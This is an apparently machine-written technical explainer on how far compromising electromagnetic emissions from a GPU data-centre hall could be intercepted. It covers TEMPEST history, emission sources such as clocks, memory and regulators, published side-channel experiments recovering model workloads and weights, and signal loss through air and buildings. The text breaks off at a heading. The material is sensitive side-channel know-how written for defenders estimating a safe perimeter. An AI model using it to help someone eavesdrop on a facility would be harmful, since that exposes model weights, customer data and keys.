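# How far the emissions of a GPU hall can be intercepted

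## Compromising emissions and what interception range means

Electronic equipment gives off unintended signals, called emissions. Every changing current produces an electromagnetic field, and some of the field's energy escapes through the air as radio waves or along nearby cables and pipes as small electrical disturbances. An emission is a compromising emanation if an eavesdropper could recover from it some of the data the equipment is processing. The US government calls the study and control of compromising emanations TEMPEST, which is a code name and not an acronym, according to the glossary of the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security.

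A GPU hall is a large room in a data centre that holds thousands of accelerators in racks. These are the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that AI companies use to train and run their models. Switches pass data between the accelerators, and power converters reduce the incoming supply to the roughly one volt that a chip needs. All of this equipment produces emissions. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service might want to use these emissions to learn whether the hall is busy, what sort of job it is running, or the data itself, such as a model's weights, a customer's text or an encryption key. The hall's owner wants to know how far away such a listener could be.

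Breaking in over the network is usually easier than intercepting emissions. In *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memo for Senator Ron Wyden, Jaikaran and Benson (2026) judge that ordinary cyberattacks succeed so often that attackers need to intercept emissions only in unusual circumstances. They add that a foreign intelligence service may still sometimes prefer interception, because passive collection is less likely to be detected.

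An emission can leave the hall by radiation or conduction. A radiated emission crosses the air as an electromagnetic field, which weakens as it spreads and passes through walls. A conducted emission travels along metal. *TEMPEST*, an internal article that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007, lists signal lines, power lines, telephone lines and water pipes among the conductors that can pick up a machine's signals and carry them away. Planning a site boundary means considering both kinds of emission, since a cable or pipe can carry a signal under the fence, and the relevant distance is then the length of the conductor.

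### Signal, noise and field

The power that reaches a receiver outside can be millions or billions of times smaller than the power that left the rack, so engineers state the ratio in decibels (dB). A power ratio in decibels is ten times its base-ten logarithm, so a factor of 10 is 10 dB and a factor of 100 is 20 dB. Decibels let engineers add losses instead of multiplying them. For example, a signal that loses 20 dB in the air and 10 dB in a wall loses 30 dB in total, a factor of 1,000.

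Whether a receiver can use the remaining signal depends on what else it picks up. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else, and the noise floor is the power the receiver picks up when the wanted signal is absent. An SNR of 20 dB means the signal has 100 times the power of the noise.

Many emissions consist of a carrier and its modulation. The carrier is a steady oscillation, such as one produced by a clock circuit or a power converter's switching. Modulation is any change in the carrier's strength or timing that follows something else, such as the amount of work a chip is doing. If a converter switches 500,000 times a second and its load rises and falls 1,000 times a second, a receiver would find a strong line at 500 kHz and weaker ones at 499 and 501 kHz. Any information about the load is in the weaker lines, since the strong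 one shows only that the converter is on.

How fast an emission fades depends on how many wavelengths the receiver is from the source. Far from the source, in the far field, the emission travels as an ordinary radio wave and its power falls with the square of the distance. *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, Markus Kuhn's 2005 proposal for public test limits, gives this loss as 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance. Closer to the source, in the near field, most of the energy stays bound to the source, and the received power can fall with the sixth power of distance, or 60 dB for a tenfold increase. The near field of a small source ends about a sixth of a wavelength away. That is half a metre at 100 MHz, where the wavelength is 3 metres, but about 95 metres for a converter switching at 500 kHz, where the wavelength is 600 metres. A car park 50 metres from the hall is therefore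 in the far field of some emissions and the near field of others, so no single rule for loss with distance applies to both.

### Detecting a hall and reading its data

Detecting that equipment is running takes much less signal than recovering the data inside it, so it can be done from farther away. Much of the difference comes from bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies a receiver picks up. A steady carrier stays at one frequency, so a receiver can detect it with a narrow bandwidth that shuts out most of the noise. Recovering data requires following rapid changes in the signal, which takes a wider bandwidth and lets in more noise. Kuhn notes that the noise power a receiver picks up grows in proportion to its bandwidth.

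As an illustration, a receiver with a bandwidth of 1 kHz takes in 10,000 times less noise, or 40 dB less, than one with a bandwidth of 10 MHz. If the steady carrier and the data signal arrive with equal power, and both travel through open air in the far field, the 40 dB difference corresponds to a factor of 100 in distance. Someone who could detect a hall's carrier at a kilometre could then recover data only within 10 metres. Kuhn points out, however, that the sharp pulses of digital circuits spread their energy over a very wide band, so a wider receiver also collects more of the signal, which narrows the gap between the two ranges for emissions of that type.

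Many cases fall between these two tasks. An emission may rise and fall with the workload, and so show an outsider when a job starts or stops, without revealing any of what the chips are computing. NSA's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992) makes a similar distinction. It requires testers to measure and record any emission they find that is correlated with the data, but generally does not require them to decide whether an emission below the limit is compromising. A report that someone has "picked up" a machine may mean that they recovered its data, that they found an emission correlated with the data, or only that they could tell the machine was on.

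### The four things that fix a range

An interception range is the greatest distance at which a stated receiver could recover a stated kind of information. A figure in metres alone is not a range in this sense, because distance is only one term in the calculation. In Kuhn's version, the eavesdropper's SNR rises with the strength of the emission, the antenna gain and the gain from signal processing. It falls with distance, loss in walls, radio noise at the listening post and the receiver's own noise. The range is the distance at which the SNR drops to the lowest value that still allows the information to be recovered. It depends on the information sought, the receiver, the place and the time available.

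The secret determines how much SNR the eavesdropper needs and how many chances they have to get it. A screen redraws the same picture many times a second, and a server may use the same key for many operations, but a particular customer's sentence may pass through a chip only once. The receiver and its location constrain each other. A larger antenna collects more signal, but Kuhn counts only the gain of antennas that an eavesdropper could use covertly, and a large antenna may attract attention in a spot with a clear view of the building. The location also determines how many walls the signal must pass through and how much background noise there is.

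Listening for longer can extend the interception range if the signal repeats. When a receiver adds up aligned copies of the same signal, the signal grows faster than the noise, and the SNR improves in proportion to the number of copies. This improvement is one form of processing gain. A hundred copies give a gain of 20 dB, which in open air in the far field could increase the range tenfold, from 10 metres to 100. The receiver must align the copies exactly, however, and Kuhn found that drift in the oscillators of graphics cards limited how many screen refreshes a simple receiver could average.

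In one experiment, Kuhn received text from the screen of a Toshiba laptop at 10 metres, through two intermediate offices and three plasterboard walls, with an omnidirectional antenna, by averaging 12 screen refreshes over 160 milliseconds. Changing the information sought, the receiver, the place or the averaging time would change the distance. Reception worked at 10 metres, but that was not necessarily the maximum distance, and the result concerns one laptop of the 1990s.

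The controlled distance is the distance around the equipment within which the owner can stop anyone from placing or operating a receiver. The owner wants this distance to exceed the interception range for every secret worth protecting.

### Bell Labs and the four defences

The concern dates from the Second World War. According to NSA, the US Army and Navy were then enciphering their teletypewriter traffic with a Bell Telephone mixing device, the 131-B2. A researcher testing one in a Bell laboratory noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab each time the machine stepped, and found that he could read the plain text of the message from the spikes. The Signal Corps, which ran the Army's communications, doubted that anyone could do this in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the street from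 a Signal Corps cipher centre and about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded signals for about an hour and, three or four hours later, had recovered about 75 per cent of the text.

Bell then proposed shielding, which encloses the machine in metal; filtering, which blocks signals on power and signal lines; and masking, which hides one device's signal among those of others. Bell built a mixer with shielding and filtering, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat and hindered maintenance and operation. The Corps instead relied on distance, the last of the four classic defences, and advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. The problem then got little attention until 1951, when the CIA reported that it had read plain text from the same mixer about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters suppressed the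 conducted signals fairly well. For the radiated signals, the Armed Forces Security Agency, NSA's predecessor, ordered stations to control 200 feet in all directions, run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or get a waiver.

Neither zone was based on a calculated interception range. A zone 100 feet across reaches only 50 feet from its centre, less than the 80 feet at which Bell's engineers had just read the traffic. NSA called the 200-foot figure "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone the agency believed most stations could maintain, though the agency also thought interception at that distance would be exceedingly difficult with the instruments of the day.

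Jaikaran and Benson list the same four defences but differ from the article they cite on two of them. They describe filtering as adding information to an emission, or removing information from it, to interfere with its travel through space, whereas Bell meant it for signals on wires. They give the safe zone as "many hundreds of feet", larger than either zone in the article. They also suggest that data centres now mask their own signals by running so many machines at once, but give no measurements to support this.

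### What the government has not published

The emission limits that equipment must meet to pass a US government TEMPEST test are classified. When a member of the public asked NSA for 22 TEMPEST documents in 1998, the agency released parts of two. One was the 1992 test standard, with about half its text blacked out, including the limits. Kuhn wrote in 2005 that the reasoning behind the limits was also secret, and Jaikaran and Benson confirm that the technical specifications were still not public in January 2026. The public limits on radio interference can't be used instead, because they are meant to protect radio and television reception, and Kuhn explains that an eavesdropper can use much weaker signals than those that would disturb a broadcast.

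An owner who had the secret limits could not work out an interception range from them alone. Testers measure radiated emissions one metre from the equipment, and NSA warns in the standard that passing equipment may still radiate compromising emissions beyond that distance. The standard applies to individual pieces of equipment, not facilities, so it does not cover the effect of a building or of several thousand machines in one room.

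The government's distance figures are barely more useful. NSA wrote that emissions may travel through the air for "a half mile or more in some cases", and along conductors for a mile or more. The released text doesn't tie either figure to a machine, a receiver or a test, though whole sections of the article remain blacked out. NSA was writing about teletypewriters and cipher equipment of the mid-twentieth century, whose relays and contacts switched far larger currents, far more slowly, than a signal line in a modern server does. Half a mile (800 metres) might be too high or too low for a GPU hall, and the article gives no way to tell which.

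A figure from the 2026 memo is more likely to be quoted but has less support. Jaikaran and Benson write that an eavesdropper could place antennas "as far as a mile away from a device", given the right orientation and little interference. They cite *TEMPEST*, a 2025 article on the intelligence commentary website Grey Dynamics, which places the eavesdropper in "a nearby parking lot or building" but gives no figure in miles and reports no measurement. The NSA article mentions a mile only for conducted emissions, which may have been confused with radiated emissions. The memo's figure should not be treated as a measurement in any estimate.

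In March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to review the threat from compromising emissions for the first time since 1986 (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). They also asked whether the government could release more information without harming its sources and methods. Until it does, outsiders can only estimate the interception range for a GPU hall from public physics and measurements.

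## What accelerators, switches and power converters emit

Estimating the interception range starts with each emission's strength, its frequency and what makes it vary. The cause of the variation determines what an eavesdropper could learn. Workload-dependent emissions change only with the kind and amount of work a chip is doing, while data-dependent emissions change with the numbers it is processing.

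The sources in a GPU hall emit at frequencies from about a hundred kilohertz to tens of gigahertz. The clock frequencies below come from consumer graphics cards. The other frequencies are typical engineering values, not measurements of any particular machine.

| Source | Approximate frequency | What varies the emission | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip core clock | 1–3 GHz | Switching in the compute units | Workload and data |
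| Memory clock | 0.4–7.5 GHz | Memory speed, reads and writes | Workload |
| Memory refresh | 100–500 kHz | Memory traffic | Probably workload |
| Chip voltage regulators | 0.3–3 MHz | Current the chip draws | Workload, and data under special conditions |
| Copper links and switches | Up to tens of GHz | The bits in transit | Data in principle |
| Server power supplies | 50–300 kHz | Current the whole server draws | Workload |

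### How slow changes ride on fast carriers

Most changes in a chip's activity are too slow to radiate well by themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply wires of an Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre accelerator, and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Most of the variation from AI work lay below about 20 kHz. At that frequency the wavelength is 15 km, and the near field, where the field around the wires fades very quickly with distance, extends about 2.4 km. The same variation can travel much farther through amplitude modulation, the method AM radio uses, in which it changes the strength of a faster oscillation that radiates better.

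Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, model a GPU's emission this way. Leaving out a constant phase, their formula is

s(t) = A(t)cos(2πft)

where f is the frequency of the carrier and A(t) is its strength, which follows the chip's activity. Suppose the load rises and falls g times a second and changes the carrier's strength by a fraction m, so that A(t) = 1 + m cos(2πgt). Multiplying out gives

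s(t) = cos(2πft) + (m/2)cos(2π(f + g)t) + (m/2)cos(2π(f − g)t)

The first term is the carrier, and the other two are the sidebands, the weaker lines on either side that hold the information. Each sideband has (m/2)² of the carrier's power. If the load changes the carrier's amplitude by 10 per cent (m = 0.1), each sideband is 26 dB below the carrier, and at 1 per cent it is 46 dB below. A receiver may therefore pick up the carrier easily when the sidebands are too weak to give any information about the work.

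The H200 measurement also suggests that an eavesdropper's receiver would need to be only 40 kHz wide to capture most of the variation, because variation up to 20 kHz puts the sidebands within 20 kHz of the carrier on each side. Such a receiver would take in 24 dB less noise than one 10 MHz wide. This bandwidth applies only to slow, workload-dependent variation. The regulators and capacitors on an accelerator's board smooth out fast changes before they reach the supply wires, so the probe could not show how the chip's own clock varies from one cycle to the next.

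### Core clocks

The best evidence of data-dependent emissions comes from the core clock, the oscillation that paces a GPU's compute units. Horvath and colleagues tuned a receiver to 2,565 MHz, the core clock frequency of an Nvidia RTX 4090 consumer card, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model. They kept one weight the same in some runs and randomised it in others, and with 300,000 recordings they found a statistically clear difference between the two sets. A similar test with 50,000 recordings showed that the emission also depended on the model's input.

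These were favourable conditions. The antenna was no more than a metre from the chip. The researchers also fed the card many copies of the same input at once, which reinforces any pattern in the emissions, whereas a commercial service handles many different requests together.

The core clock is also a weak source. Horvath and colleagues found much stronger radiation at the memory's frequency, and Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graphics Peeping Unit*, could hardly find the core clock's emission on any of the six consumer cards they tested. The clock also doesn't stay at one frequency. When Horvath and colleagues raised the number of inputs processed together from 32 to 128, monitoring software showed the clock rising to 2,865 MHz. They found almost no radiation at that frequency, while the emission at 2,565 MHz continued, slightly weaker. They suggest that the clock jumps between the two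 frequencies.

### Memory clocks and refresh

Memory clocks are the strongest radio sources in the published GPU tests. On the cards Zhan and colleagues examined, these clocks ran at several fixed speeds between 400 and 7,501 MHz. To save power, the card switches between speeds as its load changes, and the signal at each frequency lasts only while the memory runs at that speed. An outsider can therefore tell when the load changes but little about what happens between changes.

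Locking the memory at its top speed did not stop the Nvidia cards from leaking information. Zhan and colleagues then found a different emission at 1,000 MHz on a GTX 1650 and 1,875 MHz on an RTX 3060, one-eighth of each card's memory data rate. Its strength rose and fell with the amount of data the card read and wrote, so it carried more detail than the switching between memory speeds. A hall is more likely to resemble this case, since an accelerator that is busy around the clock is unlikely to slow its memory down.

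Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, saw a similar pattern around 5 GHz. As an RTX 3060 Ti ran a neural network, the strength of the emission rose and fell in steps with each layer's memory traffic. They could detect the same run anywhere from 5 to 6 GHz, although the memory clocks of all five cards in their study ran above 6 GHz. An estimate based only on nominal clock frequencies would therefore miss some of the emission.

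All of these memory signals reflect how much data moves and when, which was enough for Xiao and colleagues to work out a network's layers. Neither team showed that the signals depend on the values being moved. When Zhan and colleagues used the speed-switching signal to detect typing, they could time the keystrokes but found no correlation with the characters typed.

Memory cells lose charge, so the chips must also rewrite each one every few tens of milliseconds. They refresh a few rows at a time, every few microseconds. Xiao and colleagues list the refresh circuits among a GPU's carriers but give no frequency for them. A busy memory controller can postpone a refresh to finish a transfer, so heavy traffic should disturb the regular pattern.

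### Spread-spectrum clocking

A steady clock concentrates its power at one frequency, where it is most likely to break the legal limits on radio interference. Manufacturers therefore sweep the clock's frequency over a small range, a technique called spread-spectrum clocking. On the cards that Zhan and colleagues tested, this split the memory clock's single spectral line into at least 121 lines, 30 to 33 kHz apart, over at least 4 MHz. If the lines shared the power equally, each would be about 21 dB weaker than the original.

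Spreading the clock does not change the total power or remove the information. In the model that Xiao and colleagues use, the workload modulates every line in the same way. Because the lines are evenly spaced, a receiver can add them together again. Zhan and colleagues used this method to recover the clock's on-off pattern even when the individual lines were too weak to see. Spreading therefore makes the clock harder to spot but does not hide the workload from someone who expects a spread clock.

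### Regulators and power supplies

The voltage regulator beside each accelerator switches rapidly, which produces a carrier signal. Zhan and colleagues note that activity in the circuits a regulator feeds can modulate this signal. Because the regulator responds to the chip's total current, its emission should mainly reveal the chip's overall level of activity.

Experiments disagree about whether a GPU's power consumption also depends on the data it processes. For *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues held a three-dollar magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. The signal depended on the type of operation and the size of the input but not on its values. For *Hot Pixels* (2023), researchers made GPUs repeat a calculation that flipped a chosen number of bits each time, and averaged power, frequency and temperature over 20 seconds.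 The GPUs' behaviour did depend on the number of flipped bits.

The two results are compatible. *Hot Pixels* used a program that flipped the same number of bits repeatedly, so a tiny difference could accumulate. In a real neural network, thousands of compute units process different values at once, and the differences largely average out. For a regulator in a working hall, Maia and colleagues' result is the better guide.

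Server power supplies convert mains electricity to a lower voltage for the whole machine. They also work by switching, but each one feeds several accelerators along with processors and fans, so its emission follows their combined load. At 100 kHz the near field extends almost 500 metres, so the supplies radiate poorly through the air and their signals are more likely to escape through the power cable.

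### Copper links and switches

Accelerators in the same rack often exchange data over copper. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second on one pair of wires typically uses four voltage levels, so each symbol represents two bits and the link sends 50 billion symbols a second. The signal can therefore alternate between levels at up to 25 GHz. Because the signal encodes the data, any radiation from it depends on the data.

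Recovering the data would be very difficult, however. The two wires of a pair carry opposite currents whose fields nearly cancel, and only the imbalance between them radiates. A receiver would also need a bandwidth of about 25 GHz, which lets in 58 dB more noise than the 40 kHz that would be enough to follow slow changes in workload. Transmitters usually scramble the bits to even out the signal, but the pattern is published, so scrambling gives no secrecy.

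A switch has many such links, plus its own chip clock and regulators. Many links send filler symbols when idle, so their emissions may change little with traffic. The switch chip's power draw could reveal more about traffic. No published measurement of a data-centre switch's emissions was found. The nearest published work found is *What's Your NIC Whispering?* (2026), on recognising network attacks from the electromagnetic leakage of a network card, which handles far less traffic than a switch.

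### Consumer cards and data-centre servers

All the radio measurements of GPUs described so far used consumer cards. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no public measurement of the radio emissions of a data-centre server. The H200 recording comes closest, but it measured current in a wire. Estimates for a hall must therefore extrapolate from desktop computers, which have different memory, cases and cables.

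Memory is probably the most important difference between consumer cards and data-centre accelerators. Consumer cards have separate memory chips on the circuit board, connected to the GPU by copper tracks a few centimetres long. Data-centre accelerators such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes HBM's architecture as fundamentally different from that of consumer memory. Its connections are only millimetres long, and each wire carries data more slowly. The field of a small current loop is proportional to the loop's area, so a loop with a tenth of the length and a tenth of the height would produce a field 100 times weaker, a drop of 40 dB. This is only an illustration, since the package and heat sink may also radiate, but it suggests that the memory emissions of consumer cards are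 stronger than those of an H200.

A metal case only partly contains the signal. When Zhan and colleagues moved their cards from a case with a translucent side panel to an all-metal one, the signal weakened in the directions the panel had faced but remained detectable several metres away in many others. A rack server is also a metal box with openings for air and cables, and the cables can carry high-frequency currents outside. A slot radiates efficiently when its length is about half a wavelength, or 6 cm at 2.5 GHz.

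Replacing copper cables with optical fibre removes the cables as antennas, because fibre carries light and gives off no radio signal along its length. The electronics remain in the modules at each end, which convert between light and electrical signals and often sit in sockets on the front of a switch, where there is little shielding.

A server with eight accelerators can draw about ten kilowatts, many times as much as a desktop computer. Its power converters handle much larger currents, so their low-frequency emissions may well be stronger than a desktop's.

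### How interference law limits the strength of a source

Without measurements, legal limits on radio interference are the best public guide to how strong a server's emissions are. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets limits for digital equipment in section 15.109 of its rules (eCFR, *Radiated emission limits*). Data-centre equipment usually falls into Class A, for equipment not intended for homes. Class A limits are field strengths in microvolts per metre (µV/m), 10 metres from the equipment.

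| Frequency | Class A limit at 10 m | Equivalent radiated power |
|---|---|---|
| 30–88 MHz | 90 µV/m | −46 dBm |
| 88–216 MHz | 150 µV/m | −41 dBm |
| 216–960 MHz | 210 µV/m | −38 dBm |
| Above 960 MHz | 300 µV/m | −35 dBm |

The last column is a calculation, not part of the rule. A radio wave with field strength E carries E²/377 watts through each square metre, which is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts at 300 µV/m. At 10 metres, a source that radiated equally in all directions would spread its power over a sphere with an area of 1,257 square metres, so its total power would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ watts, or 0.3 microwatts. The general formula is P = (E × d)²/30, with E in volts per metre and d, the distance from the source, in metres. Engineers usually state such powers in dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt, and 0.3 microwatts is about −35 dBm.

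All worked examples from here on use one set of illustrative numbers, the reference case. Its source power is −35 dBm, the highest value in the table, which corresponds to the frequencies of core and memory clocks.

The international standard CISPR 32, from the radio interference committee of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives similar values. According to emcweb, an engineering reference site, the standard's average Class A limit at 3 metres is 56 dBµV/m (decibels relative to 1 µV/m) from 1 to 3 GHz and 60 dBµV/m from 3 to 6 GHz. These convert to −39 and −35 dBm. The peak limits are 20 dB higher, so a short burst could be 100 times as powerful as the average limit allows.

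The figure of −35 dBm is a legal ceiling, and a given server may be far below it. In some cases the ceiling is also incomplete:

- The FCC table starts at 30 MHz, so it does not cover the basic switching frequencies of regulators and power supplies. Limits on conducted emissions cover part of that range.
- Above 1 GHz, a CISPR 32 test measures 1 MHz of spectrum at a time. A clock spread evenly over 4 MHz would show only a quarter of its power in each measurement, so its total could be 6 dB above the limit and still pass.
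- CISPR 32 applies only to equipment with a supply of up to 600 volts, according to IEC's *CISPR 32:2015* (2015), so a converter with an 800-volt input would fall outside it.

The limits also apply to products, not halls. The British edition of the standard, *Electromagnetic compatibility of multimedia equipment* (British Standards Institution), has no requirements for testing equipment where it is installed, and such tests cannot be used to show compliance. CISPR (2019) lists a separate report on measuring large equipment in place, but only as guidance. A server can therefore pass in a laboratory and then radiate more in a rack with a poorly fitted panel or a badly shielded cable.

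A server that stays well below the limit may still leak information. The limits exist to protect radio reception, so the tests check only whether an emission is too strong, not whether it varies with the data. A weak signal carrying part of an encryption key would pass. The GPUs in the experiments above were ordinary retail products. Their makers use spread-spectrum clocking to meet the limits, but it did not stop Zhan and colleagues from following the workload.

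## Signal loss between the rack and a receiver outside

The reference case starts with a server that radiates −35 dBm, the legal limit above 960 MHz. Test laboratories measure this power outside the chassis, so the figure already accounts for the chassis's shielding, and subtracting a separate chassis loss would count it twice.

The rack adds little signal loss that an owner can rely on. Its perforated doors would block much of a gigahertz wave if the rack were enclosed in metal on every side, but most racks have gaps at the top, at the base and around the cables. The reference case therefore assumes no loss from the rack.

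### Loss in open air

Once the signal leaves the rack it spreads out. The standard formula comes from ITU's *Calculation of free-space attenuation* (2024), a recommendation of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications. With distance d in metres and frequency f in MHz, it is

loss in dB = 20 log d + 20 log f − 27.55

At 1 GHz the loss is about 52 dB at 10 metres, 72 dB at 100 metres and 92 dB at 1,000 metres. Every doubling of distance adds 6 dB.

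The formula includes a frequency term because it assumes a receiving antenna with no directional gain, which collects power from an area of λ²/4π, where λ is the wavelength. That area is 72 square centimetres at 1 GHz and a hundred times larger at 100 MHz. Air absorbs almost none of the signal at these frequencies, and an eavesdropper can make up for the smaller area with a larger antenna, so a high frequency does not protect a hall in the way that distance does.

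### Ground and obstacles

Near the ground, the loss grows faster than the formula predicts. A second copy of the signal reaches the receiver after bouncing off the ground, and at long range the two copies nearly cancel. Beyond a crossover distance of about 4πh₁h₂/λ, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the source and the receiver, the loss follows

loss in dB = 40 log d − 20 log(h₁h₂)

so a tenfold increase in distance costs 40 dB instead of 20. For a server 2 metres above flat ground and a receiver at 1.5 metres, the crossover at 1 GHz is about 125 metres. At 1 km the loss is 110 dB, which is 18 dB more than in free space.

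Buildings in the way add more loss. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-phone standards, has a formula for the loss on streets with no line of sight. At 1 GHz it gives about 93 dB at 100 metres and 128 dB at 1 km, which is about 20 and 36 dB more than in free space.

An owner should be cautious about relying on either effect. If an eavesdropper raises the receiver in the first example to a height of 30 metres, on a hillside or the tenth floor of a building, the crossover moves out to 2.5 km and the extra ground loss disappears at shorter distances. The added height may also clear the obstacles. The reference case therefore uses the free-space formula throughout, which suits an eavesdropper with a clear view.

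### Low-frequency magnetic fields

The formula does not apply to regulators and power supplies, because a receiver near the site may be in the near field of their switching frequencies. There the magnetic field of a small current loop falls with the cube of distance. Received power is proportional to the square of the field, which gives the 60 dB loss for a tenfold increase in distance described earlier. A loop of 10 square centimetres carrying 1 ampere produces a field along its axis of 200 picotesla at 1 metre, 0.2 picotesla at 10 metres and 0.0002 picotesla at 100 metres. The Earth's field is about 50 million picotesla, but it is steady, and a receiver can distinguish it from a rapidly changing field.

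The cube law holds only in the near field, and only if the loop is small compared with the distance. The supply and return conductors of a long power cable or busbar may run the length of the hall, and close to them the field falls with the square of distance. If some of the current returns by another route, such as building steel, the field falls even more slowly.

Concrete, brick and glass hardly weaken these magnetic fields. The 20 dB that the reference case allows for a building applies to radio waves, so it should not be subtracted here.

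### Loss through an ordinary building

The most widely used public model of radio signal loss through buildings is ITU's *Prediction of building entry loss* (2023), known as P.2109. It covers about 80 MHz to 100 GHz. Its main purpose is to predict interference between radio services, so it describes signals entering a building, but the loss is the same for signals leaving.

The model sorts buildings into two classes. Thermally efficient buildings contain metal in their insulation, such as coated windows and foil-backed panels, and traditional buildings do not. The age of the building doesn't matter. For each class the model gives a range of losses, because loss varies greatly between buildings and between positions in the same building:

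L = 10 log(10^(A/10) + 10^(B/10) + 10^(−0.3))

A and B are each normally distributed in decibels. At 1 GHz, for traditional buildings, A has a median of 12.64 dB and a standard deviation of 9.6 dB, and B has a median of 9.1 dB and a standard deviation of 4.5 dB. For thermally efficient buildings, A has a median of 28.19 dB and a standard deviation of 13.5 dB, and B has a median of 27.8 dB and a standard deviation of 9.4 dB. The following losses take A and B at the same percentile.

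| Building class, 1 GHz | Loss that 90% of positions exceed | Median loss | Loss that 10% of positions exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 6 dB | 14 dB | 25 dB |
| Thermally efficient | 17 dB | 31 dB | 47 dB |

At 2.5 GHz, close to a GPU's core clock, the medians barely change.

The reference case uses 20 dB for an ordinary building, which lies between the two medians. According to the Wireless Innovation Forum, an industry group that works on spectrum sharing, the FCC has suggested a mix of 70 per cent traditional and 30 per cent thermally efficient buildings, and that mix has a median of about 18 dB at 1 GHz. But 20 dB is not a safe minimum, because in the model the signal loses less than that at about three-quarters of positions in traditional buildings and about one in six in thermally efficient ones.

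P.2109 has no class for a windowless industrial hall, and ITU says the method is not site-specific. It also assumes that the indoor equipment could be anywhere in the building, whereas a rack's position is known. Other models give very different losses. *5G 3GPP-like Channel Models for Outdoor Urban Microcellular and Macrocellular Environments* (2016) fits measured losses for high-loss buildings with 10 log(10 + 5f²), where f is in GHz. This gives only 12 dB at 1 GHz, against 31 dB for ITU's thermally efficient class. Part of the gap may arise because ITU also counts losses on the path through the interior. A 19 dB difference in loss changes the free-space distance by a factor of nine.

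Details of the building can matter more than the choice of model. *Measured and Modeled Outdoor Indoor Coverage at 28 GHz* (Chizhik, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with measurements on 280 links into modern offices. The model that 3GPP recommends had a typical error of 14.7 dB, while a simple model that accounted for the building's orientation and outer wall materials had an error of 4.9 dB.

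### Concrete, coated glass and metal

3GPP's formula for the loss through concrete is 5 + 4f dB, with f in GHz, which gives 9 dB at 1 GHz and 67 dB at 15.5 GHz. The second figure looks far too high. *Experimental Analysis and Modeling of Penetration Loss for Building Materials* (2024) reports a gap of about 43 dB between measurement and the 3GPP model at 15.5 GHz, and concrete is the only one of the model's usual materials with a predicted loss that large. The measured loss was therefore probably about 24 dB. Loss also depends on the concrete's thickness and moisture, so an owner can't rely on a single table value for "concrete".

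Plain glass is nearly transparent to radio waves. In the same measurements, ordinary double glazing weakened the signal by just under 4 dB at 5 GHz. Coated glass blocks much more, because its thin heat-reflecting metal layer also reflects radio. Pauli and Moldan (2008), in *Schirmung elektromagnetischer Wellen im persönlichen Umfeld*, a guide for the Bavarian environment agency, give about 30 dB for standard coated glazing at mobile-phone frequencies. At 28 GHz, Chizhik and colleagues found a median loss of 46 dB for a signal arriving square to the building and a further 15 dB for one arriving at an angle. An eavesdropper directly opposite a wall therefore has an advantage over one at an angle to it.

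A building may block less of a signal than its window glass would suggest. *Outdoor-to-Indoor 28 GHz Wireless Measurements in Manhattan* (2022) reports a loss of 40 dB through one coated window and less than 1 dB through traditional glass. But the loss into the buildings with coated glass was only 20 dB higher than into the one with traditional glass, probably because some of the signal got in by other routes.

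At 1 GHz, radio waves die away within a few thousandths of a millimetre of aluminium, so no measurable signal passes through a sheet 0.8 mm thick. Pauli and Moldan tested cladding made of panels of that thickness, each 20 cm wide, and found that it shielded well, but somewhat less well at lower frequencies because of the joints between panels. They warn that signal losses in real buildings can be much lower than in the laboratory.

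### Why openings decide the figure

If a hall's walls reduce a signal by 30 dB and openings make up 1 per cent of the wall area, the walls let through a thousandth of the power that reaches them, while the openings let through all of it. In total, about 1.1 per cent of the power gets out, a loss of 19.6 dB. Replacing the walls with 60 dB ones, which let through a thousand times less power, would increase the loss by only 0.4 dB, to 20.0 dB.

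This sum treats the openings as large compared with the wavelength, which is 30 cm at 1 GHz. A loading door or an air intake is easily large enough. A small round hole passes much less signal than expected for its area, but a long narrow gap can pass much more, so the crack around a badly fitting door may leak as much as an open window.

Air intakes matter because a hall cooled with outside air needs many of them. Pauli and Moldan found that metal blinds with horizontal slats reflected nearly all of a wave with a horizontal electric field and passed nearly all of one with a vertical field, almost regardless of whether the blinds were open or shut. A metal louvre over an air intake has much the same shape and probably behaves the same way. Metal fly screen with a 1 mm mesh did far better, weakening signals by over 30 dB in the lower gigahertz range.

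A cable or metal pipe can pick up a signal inside the hall and radiate it outside, whether it enters through a wall, the floor or the roof. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, an article in *In Compliance*, a trade magazine for electromagnetic compatibility engineers, describes projects that filtered the power lines but not the data lines, because the data lines came in through the floor slab. Rooftop equipment adds more conductors, since its ducts, refrigerant pipes and control wiring run down into the hall. The rods that hang ducts and pipes from a ceiling can pierce its shielding hundreds or thousands of times.

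The article also compares two secure rooms. In one, the builders had treated many of the openings with radio-frequency doors, filters and shielded vents, but the room had windows and only foil in its walls. Its shielding averaged at least 55 dB less than that of a room built to NSA's standard, and was 80 dB less at the worst point. Testers took these readings before the builders put up the last layer of drywall, whose screws pierce the foil and would probably have weakened the shielding further. The test frequencies differed slightly between the rooms, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

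### Purpose-built shielded rooms

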